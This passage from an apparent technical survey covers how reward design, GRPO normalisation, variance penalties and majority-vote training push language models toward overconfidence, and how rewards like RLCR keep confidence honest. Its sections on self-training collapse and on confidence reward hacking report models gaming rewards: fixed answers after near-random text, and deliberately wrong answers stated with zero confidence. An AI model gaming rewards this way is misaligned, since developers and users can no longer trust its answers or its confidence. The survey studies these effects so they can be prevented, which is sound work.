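| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong | Prefers hedged right to direct wrong | Prefers direct right to hedged right |
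|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7% → 60.2% | 26.5% → 68.1% | 100.0% → 59.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3% → 65.8% | 47.1% → 78.1% | 100.0% → 73.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% → 52.1% | 25.4% → 58.6% | 100.0% → 66.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 5.6% → 57.2% | 35.1% → 68.2% | 99.9% → 73.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 26.7% → 46.0% | 32.0% → 50.8% | 78.6% → 61.9% |

Before the change, the recent models almost always preferred the direct version, whether the answer was right or wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama chose the hedged wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. The bias was usually weaker on the other sets, and the AllenAI model already preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Across all sets and models, hedging a right answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely to beat a direct wrong one. After the change, this penalty was close to zero.

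Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model always scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged one, as it should. Afterwards it did so only 59.9% of the time. The method makes such a drop likely. The average hedged and direct vectors differ only along *p*, so removing that part makes the two averages identical. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, as is usual, hedged and direct versions then get the same average score on the examples used to find *p*. This removes a fixed penalty on hedging but doesn't teach the model when hedging is appropriate. The model now scores the hedged version higher for about 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, a modest difference in the right direction.

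The correction hardly changed general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, was 70.1% before and after. In the 257 cases where the preferred answer changed, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty than the previous ones (3.3 against 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

The researchers also removed directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. This raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B. For the Skywork Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so the removed directions must have carried useful information.

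### Does the correction last through training?

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the hedging correction, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt it, because correcting one bias made another fault worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted points for length. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

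Without the length penalty, stated confidence stayed at its original level, even though this reward model had almost always preferred direct wrong answers in the matched test. A bias in the grader therefore doesn't always show up in the trained model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction will work in training, because the result depends on the model being trained. They recommend trying the corrected reward on at least two models and checking the models' answers for changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. Their re-test of the March method covered only length.

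There is some evidence that a different correction can last. Leng and colleagues attached high or low confidence scores at random to good and bad answers, then trained the reward model to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this reward model had an expected calibration error on school mathematics 6.4 points lower than one trained with an uncorrected reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. But it had learned little about which of its answers to doubt, since it had only about a 55% chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50%.

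### Blanket hedging and ambiguous hedges

A judge that no longer penalises hedges may let a model hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises excess hedges to stop models from gaming the judge with systematic hedging. Longer descriptions can include more hedges without penalty, and each hedge beyond the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.9. Five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%. The penalty counts hedges without checking whether they are justified, so an honest description of a blurred photograph could lose marks.

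Models' spontaneous hedges are currently a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. Rewarding more hedges of this kind would make answers more cautious without helping readers much to identify the wrong ones.

The same phrase also means different things to different people. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort models' phrases by strength, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models are inconsistent too, with the order of their phrases from least to most confident changing between datasets.

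A judge that converts words into probabilities trains the model to use those words as the judge interprets them, which may differ from how people do. Suppose a model is 60% sure and writes "probably", which the judge converts to 80%. The expected Brier loss is 0.28. If the judge converts "possibly" to 50%, that word has an expected loss of 0.25, so training favours it. People who take "possibly" to mean 20% will then trust the answer too little, even though the judge's records show good calibration. If the model also states a percentage, the judge can score the number directly, but the evaluator still has to check how people interpret the words.

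## When a penalty on variance trains overconfidence

A reward model can learn to penalise hedging by accident, but developers sometimes penalise variance on purpose, hoping to make a model more reliable. Whether this does harm depends on which variance they penalise. If they penalise the uncertainty a model states, the harm is easy to calculate.

### A penalty on stated probabilities

Suppose a developer trains a model on the Brier loss plus a penalty of $k\,q(1-q)$, where *q* is the probability the model reports and *k* sets the strength. The penalty is largest for a report of 50% and zero for 0% or 100%. If the event has probability *p*, the expected loss is

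$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + k\,q(1-q).$$

Without the penalty, the honest report *q* = *p* is best. With it, the slope of the expected loss is 2(*q* − *p*) + *k*(1 − 2*q*). For *k* below 1, the slope is zero at

$$q = \frac{p-k/2}{1-k}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q-\tfrac12 = \frac{p-\tfrac12}{1-k},$$

and results below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1. The penalty therefore multiplies the report's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − *k*).

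| True probability | Best report, *k* = 0.1 | Best report, *k* = 0.2 | Best report, *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 72% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

With *k* = 0.4, the model gets its lowest penalised loss by claiming certainty about everything that is at least 80% likely, so users can no longer tell an 80% chance from a certainty. The developer can't see this problem in the penalised loss, which improves from 0.294 to 0.283 when the model moves from an honest 70% to 83%, while its Brier loss worsens from 0.210 to 0.228.

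At *k* = 1 the *q*² terms cancel and leave *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*, which is the expected distance between report and outcome. This score is improper because a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. The penalty does no harm when the evidence settles the question, because the best report for *p* = 1 is still 100%.

### The same penalty on a numerical forecast

Forecasts of quantities behave similarly. Suppose a model forecasts a normal distribution with the right mean and a stated variance *s*², and the true variance is *v*. Apart from a constant, its expected logarithmic loss is log *s* + *v*/(2*s*²), which is lowest at *s*² = *v*. Adding a penalty of *ks*²/2 gives

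$$\log s + \frac{v}{2s^2} + \frac{k s^2}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad s^2 = \frac{\sqrt{1+4kv}-1}{2k}.$$

With *v* = 4 and *k* = 0.25, the best stated variance is about 2.47. The model's 90% range then extends 2.59 units either side of the mean instead of the correct 3.29, and contains only about 80% of outcomes.

The distortion grows with the true variance. With the same *k*, the stated variance that scores best is close to 0.1 when the true variance is 0.1, but only 18 when the true variance is 100, so the stated 90% range contains about 52% of outcomes. The distortion also depends on the units. If the variance of 4 was in square metres and the developer switches to centimetres without changing *k*, the stated standard deviation that scores best falls to a tenth of the true one.

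### A variance penalty that leaves honesty intact

A developer can safely penalise a different variance, which is how much the stated probability changes when the model answers the same question again. The expected Brier loss already includes this variance as a term, so a further penalty only gives it more weight, and the best policy is still to report *p* every time. A model that says "70%" on every run has no variance between runs, although *q*(1 − *q*), the variance implied by its stated probability, is 0.21 each time. A developer who confuses the two variances will penalise honest doubt while trying to remove erratic behaviour.

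### The penalty hidden in a correctness-only reward

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else doesn't mention variance. But suppose a model gives answer *i* with probability $\pi_i$, and that answer has probability $p_i$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i,$$

which is linear in the answer probabilities. If A has a 70% chance and B 30%, each percentage point moved from B to A adds 0.004 to the expected reward. The gain never shrinks, so the best policy is to answer A every time.

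With two possible answers, the probability of a wrong answer equals the Brier loss with a variance penalty of *k* = 1. If a model answers A with probability *q* and B otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* when A is true and *q* when B is true. The penalised losses are the same, because (1 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* and *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the linearity argument for whole responses in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. That is a little too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that training on expected reward can, in practice, put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

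Developers usually slow this process with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, with a penalty of strength β, the best probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward. A model that starts at 70% A and 30% B would end at 78% A with β = 1, and at 99% A with β = 0.1. Developers often set β far lower, such as 0.001.

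The linearity argument concerns how often a model gives each answer. A confidence number stated alongside the answer doesn't affect a correctness-only reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, place this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum, because it is the limit of a series of rewards that punish overstatement less and less. They also note that it has no bias towards overstating or understating confidence. It doesn't discourage a model from writing "99%" once the model has learned to do so.

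### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers have known for years that post-training can damage calibration. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. On a subset of MMLU, the model was highly calibrated after its initial training and much less so after post-training. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage reduced calibration.

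Later work suggests that calibration worsens in the training stages that use preferences or rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The original version and one trained further on example answers were both better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The original training and the training on example answers both use the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule.

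Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on identical data from seven benchmarks, using example answers, DPO or reinforcement learning. They measured confidence from the probability the model gave to its chosen label or, for longer answers, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Training on example answers reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning made confidence less trustworthy. Across five open models as released, average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and confidence tended to jump from near zero to near one.

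*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a similar ECE of 0.21 for GPT-4o. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples and then with DPO had an ECE of 0.25 on medical exam questions.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition set. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error, which is ECE counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise in confidence is better evidence than the smaller rise in error.

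*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE than their original versions and separated right answers from wrong ones better, across model sizes and all three ways of measuring confidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse calibration after instruction tuning in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the result may depend on how researchers ask the questions and measure confidence.

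An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave the best signal for filtering finished answers, while training on examples was particularly good for deciding when to stop reasoning early. If a model states 99% for its better answers and 95% for its worse ones, a program can still pick the better ones, even if users should believe neither number.

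### How GRPO turns a proper score into a contest

Even a strictly proper reward can train overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question several times. For each answer, GRPO takes the reward, subtracts the average reward across all the answers to that question, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

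Suppose an event has a 70% chance, half the group reports 70% and half reports 90%, and the reward is minus the Brier loss.

| Outcome | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%" without division | Advantage of "90%" with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

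Training correctly discourages "90%" without the division. The division makes a narrow win count as much as a heavy loss, so training encourages "90%" because it wins more often. Forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate when a contest has a single prize.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first demonstrated the effect in a deliberately simple setting. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes". A minimal model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the logarithmic score as its reward. Under GRPO, it ended up reporting 1% for every category with a rate below one half and 99% for every category with a rate above one half. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division, while accuracy was 75% in both cases.

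They then trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real gene-editing experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.036, while accuracy went from 67% to 68%. PPO and RLOO, which don't use that division, also produced well-calibrated forecasts, so reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause of the miscalibration.

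Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out what GRPO aims for when groups are large. It divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. For a yes-or-no event with reports clustered around *q*, any smooth, strictly proper score makes those standard deviations proportional to 1 − *q* for "yes" and *q* for "no". The target is therefore

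$$\text{target odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the true probability is 70% and the reports cluster there, the target is 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, and it keeps moving towards certainty. This doesn't happen only if the true probability is exactly 50% and the reports are centred there.

Ye and colleagues also tested the effect on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained to search news articles and forecast real events. They compared training with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score. With either reward, the division gradually worsened both scores, but the model picked the right outcome about as often. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than resolution, according to Murphy's split of the Brier score. The forecasts became too extreme. In theory, with more than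 two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the division weights each improvement in a question's success rate *p* by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). A small improvement at a success rate of 99% counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. This adds pressure to remove the last bit of variation from questions the model nearly always gets right.

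### Rewarding agreement when nobody knows the answer

Some training methods reward consistency directly. *TTRL* (2025), an early example, has a model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every response that matches it. Related methods reward low entropy, meaning the model gives high probability to each word it writes. Neither approach needs an answer key, so developers can use them on problems that nobody has solved.

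The danger follows from the formula for β above. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 40% of runs, the right one on 35%, and scattered other answers on the rest. The wrong answer wins the vote and gets the reward. If each round of training reaches its best policy with β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the right answer's share shrinks toward zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1 whether or not it is right.

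Accuracy can still rise early in training because the most common answer is often correct. If the most common answer is right on 60% of questions but single runs are right only 45% of the time, training the model to always give the most common answer raises accuracy to 60%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority-vote training roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on held-out competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training on the correct answers.

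With the third set, of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this from a smaller model. That model correctly worked out in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Every run gave the same answer, so the model received full reward both times.

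He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five rewards based on agreement or certainty, tuning each one separately. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

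They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The researchers also found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one test they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on other problems still improved. They suggest that training on small sets changes the model only locally. Majority-vote training may therefore be useful for short runs on a few problems, although higher accuracy on other problems doesn't show that the model's confidence is justified.

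*No Free Lunch* (2025) found the same rise and fall with several internal rewards, and describes it as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. The model first stops overanalysing, but later its reasoning becomes shallow and too certain. The model's starting entropy affected how well the rewards worked, so a method that helps a hesitant model may harm one that is already decisive. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to prolong the gains by using the model's certainty selectively.

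### Penalties that can be useful

Penalising variation is reasonable on tasks with one checkable answer, such as arithmetic. A correctness-only reward does this and also removes errors. However, the model may also become certain about questions the evidence leaves open. Ma and colleagues argue that this can happen because a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, while the right answer can change abruptly. A developer can test for this by including uncertain questions in the evaluation, even if training uses only settled ones. Training can also leave a model with fewer ways of solving a problem, which pass@k may reveal.

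A penalty can target differences between a model's answers to questions that mean the same thing. If the model reports $q_1$ for one wording and $q_2$ for another, we can add $k(q_1-q_2)^2$ to the Brier loss, and the honest probability is still the best report for both. Rewarding agreement between answers to original and rephrased questions can also replace a plain majority vote. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a method that did this stayed stable on mathematics problems where majority voting declined sharply.

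A penalty on variance can teach the model to ignore wording that matters. "Cancel my subscription" and "pause my subscription" look alike but need different actions. An evaluator should test pairs with small but important differences alongside pairs that mean the same thing. A model that answers 0 to every question is also perfectly consistent under rewording, so some of the reward has to depend on outcomes or correct answers.

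Disagreement among several reward models is useful for a different reason. Reward models make mistakes, and training can find answers that one of them overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests a reward that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean score} - \lambda\times\text{variance of the scores}.$$

Suppose four reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all give another 0.65. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.70, but a variance of 0.12. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 1, reduces its reward to 0.58, below the second answer's 0.65. The penalty applies to doubt about the score, so it doesn't by itself discourage a model from stating uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced the exploitation of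 reward models' errors, particularly when the training labels were noisy.

A penalty on variance can still discourage hedging indirectly. If two of the four reward models give hedged answers lower scores, a hedged answer might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 while a direct one scores 0.7 from all four. The means are equal, but the hedged answer loses 0.04, the variance of its scores. If all four models lower the scores of hedged answers equally, their scores don't vary and the penalty does not reveal their shared bias. Developers should therefore run the matched-answer test on the combined reward as well as on each reward model. Too strong a penalty can also steer training away from good but unusual answers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also notes that keeping several reward models loaded takes a lot of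 memory.

### Signs to monitor during training

Entropy normally falls as a model learns, because the model stops giving some of its wrong answers, but falling entropy with flat accuracy suggests that the model is becoming surer without knowing more. The developer should measure the entropy of final answers grouped by meaning. Entropy over individual words can mislead, since the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer. In He and colleagues' comparison of two model families, the versions that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner, so a high starting entropy isn't reassuring.

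Developers can spot some warning signs without an answer key. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of runs that give the most common answer and how often that answer changes between training steps. Developers can also count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions, which would have caught the model that kept answering 0. But these checks can't detect a stable mistake that most runs share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses how much such training depends on reliable self-generated labels.

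To detect rising confidence on wrong answers, a developer needs a held-out set of questions with known answers. The developer should also track confidence on right answers. If average confidence rises from 90% to 98% on right answers and from 60% to 93% on wrong ones, the gap that helps users tell them apart has shrunk from 30 points to 5. A histogram of stated confidence can also show whether a model uses only a few values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence bunched on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after some kinds of training meant to improve calibration.

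For numerical questions, the developer can repeat the spread-error test during training to check whether spread is shrinking faster than error. If the average variance of ten answers falls from 4 to 1 but the mean squared error of their average falls only from 4.4 to 3.9, the model's spread is about half what it should be. For other questions, the developer can track the share of runs that give the most common answer. If that share rises from 70% to 95% but the answer is still right only 70% of the time, that is a sign of overconfidence.

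When these signs appear, the developer can go back to an earlier version of the model. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. A proper score is better than accuracy for making that decision. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, the logarithmic score on held-out questions began to fall early in GRPO training, yet the final model was about as accurate as the calibrated ones.

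## Designing a reward for both correctness and honest confidence

Developers who want a model to answer correctly and state its confidence honestly have to combine a correctness reward with a Brier reward, because each alone encourages only one of these. Some combinations, however, reward models for giving wrong answers on purpose.

### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple combination called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a stated confidence *q*. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of *q*. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and *z* = 0 for a wrong one, this is

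$$R = z-(q-z)^2.$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

An honest model therefore earns *p*² on average. If A has a 70% chance of being correct and B has a 30% chance, the answer "A, 70%" earns an average of 0.49, "A, 100%" earns 0.40 and "B, 30%" earns 0.09. The model does best by giving the more likely answer and reporting its true confidence. It also gains by becoming more accurate. If more careful reasoning raises its chance of being right to 80%, reporting that confidence honestly earns an average of 0.64.

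The gain is small on very hard questions, because *p*² is nearly flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a correctness-only reward but less than 0.01 to this one. As with penalties for errors, a small deduction for length could then make giving up score higher than trying. A developer can counter this with a further fixed bonus for right answers, which doesn't change the best confidence to report.

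### What RLCR achieved in training

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. The table also gives average results on six other datasets, not used in this training, that cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

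| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) | Other sets: accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
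| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, the Brier score on HotpotQA was about equal to the error rate, as it would be if the model always reported 100% confidence. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. But a model with the same accuracy that always reported 62% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.24, so most of the improvement in Brier score came from lower confidence overall, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

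Training a second model to predict whether the answers were right worked almost as well on HotpotQA. It did worse on the other datasets, and it requires running two large models.

A model trained on mathematics with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for one trained only for correctness. First training the model on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. RLCR also made stated confidence vary less between runs that reached the same answer, without separately penalizing that variation.

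### How a proper score can pay for wrong answers

Once a model has chosen its answer, a proper score gives it the best expected result for stating its true confidence. But a model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier loss of zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. A reward for correctness prevents it only if that reward is larger than the reduction in Brier loss the model gets by answering wrongly.

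If the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence earns about 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The table shows the average reward for honest answers, which is negative wherever a deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

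| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 50% chance | 70% chance | Deliberately wrong, near 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with each reward on two question-answering sets and two mathematics sets. The next table shows the model's accuracy on a modified HotpotQA, split by difficulty, and on the medium-difficulty questions in DeepMath-103K, a mathematics set.

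| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Minus the Brier loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

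Doubling the Brier loss reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. That fits the theory, because under this reward giving up earns a higher reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. By the end of training with such rewards, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The flaw doesn't appear on every dataset. On the other mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the Brier loss lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every level of difficulty. A developer who tested the reward only on BigMath would have concluded that it was safe.

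### Conditions for a reward without this flaw

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- The honest report has the best expected reward. For smooth rewards this means that $c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)=0$ at every *c*.
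- At confidences close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why the last condition is enough to stop deliberate errors, consider an honest model that is right with probability *c*. It earns

$$V(c)=c\,f(c)+(1-c)\,g(c).$$

The slope of *V* is $f(c)-g(c)+c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)$. The condition for honesty makes the last two terms cancel, leaving $f(c)-g(c)$, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. That gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative when confidence is near zero, *V* never falls, and a model can't gain by lowering its chance of being right.

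In Savage's description of proper scores, the curve of expected reward for honestly reported confidence must be convex. For a training reward to be safe, the curve must also never slope downwards. The curve for RLCR, *p*², meets both conditions. The curve for the Brier reward alone, −*p*(1 − *p*), is convex but falls until *p* reaches 50%.

RLCR only just meets the third condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. Subtracting twice the Brier loss fails it, because a right answer at 0% confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score fails it by an unlimited amount, because the loss for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0%.

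The logarithmic score still works with a smaller weight. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for confidences above roughly 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. They also suggest limiting the confidence values that enter the reward to between 0.5% and 99.5%, which makes it safe for lower confidences too.

### Averaging quizzes gives the same reward

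Kalai and colleagues' quizzes with stated penalties are another way to arrive at RLCR. In these quizzes, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) marks when the threshold for answering is *t*.

Suppose a model answers a question once, with confidence *c*, and we enter the answer in a quiz for every threshold from 0 to 1. We count it as an answer where *t* is below *c* and as an abstention elsewhere. We then average the marks, giving threshold *t* the weight 2(1 − *t*). These weights add up to 1. The average marks for a right and a wrong answer are

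$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

The proof also shows where dishonest confidence loses marks. A model that is 70% sure but states 90% enters the quizzes with thresholds between 70% and 90%, where answering loses marks on average. These losses add up to 0.04, which is the (*q* − *p*)² in the earlier formula. If the model states 50% instead, it skips the quizzes with thresholds between 50% and 70%, where answering would have gained marks on average. The missed gains also add up to 0.04.

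The weight 2(1 − *t*) falls as the threshold rises, which offsets the larger penalties at high thresholds. After weighting, the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer is the same in every quiz. This agrees with the earlier result that the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. A developer can therefore design a reward by deciding which thresholds matter most to the product's users.

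### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Reporting confidence honestly is the best policy under all of these rewards, but they differ in how much they penalise overstating and understating confidence. This difference matters because training never finds the best policy exactly. In the range that Tan and colleagues describe, the correctness-only reward is at the overconfident end because it puts all the weight on threshold 0. Moving weight towards higher thresholds increases the penalty for overstating confidence relative to the penalty for understating it.

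RLCR is in the middle. At a true chance of 70%, stating 90% or 50% costs 0.04 either way. At the underconfident end, every threshold has the same weight, and the rewards are

$$f(c)=c, \qquad g(c)=c+\ln(1-c).$$

Here, stating 90% confidence reduces the reward by 0.13, and stating 50% reduces it by 0.05. With one of the rewards on the overconfident side, the reductions are 0.018 and 0.024.

In the experiments, models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end were usually more overconfident. On BigMath, training for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, while RLCR and the equal-weight reward produced well-calibrated models. The trend also held in most tests of two other small models across the datasets. One exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format, which distorted the accuracy figures.

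The equal-weight reward may suit a product whose users are harmed more by false confidence than by needless doubt. But the small Qwen2.5 model answered 23% of medium DeepMath questions correctly with this reward, compared with 39% with the correctness-only reward. RLCR is the safer starting point, and a developer who moves away from it should check accuracy as well as calibration.

### A reward for models that choose from a list

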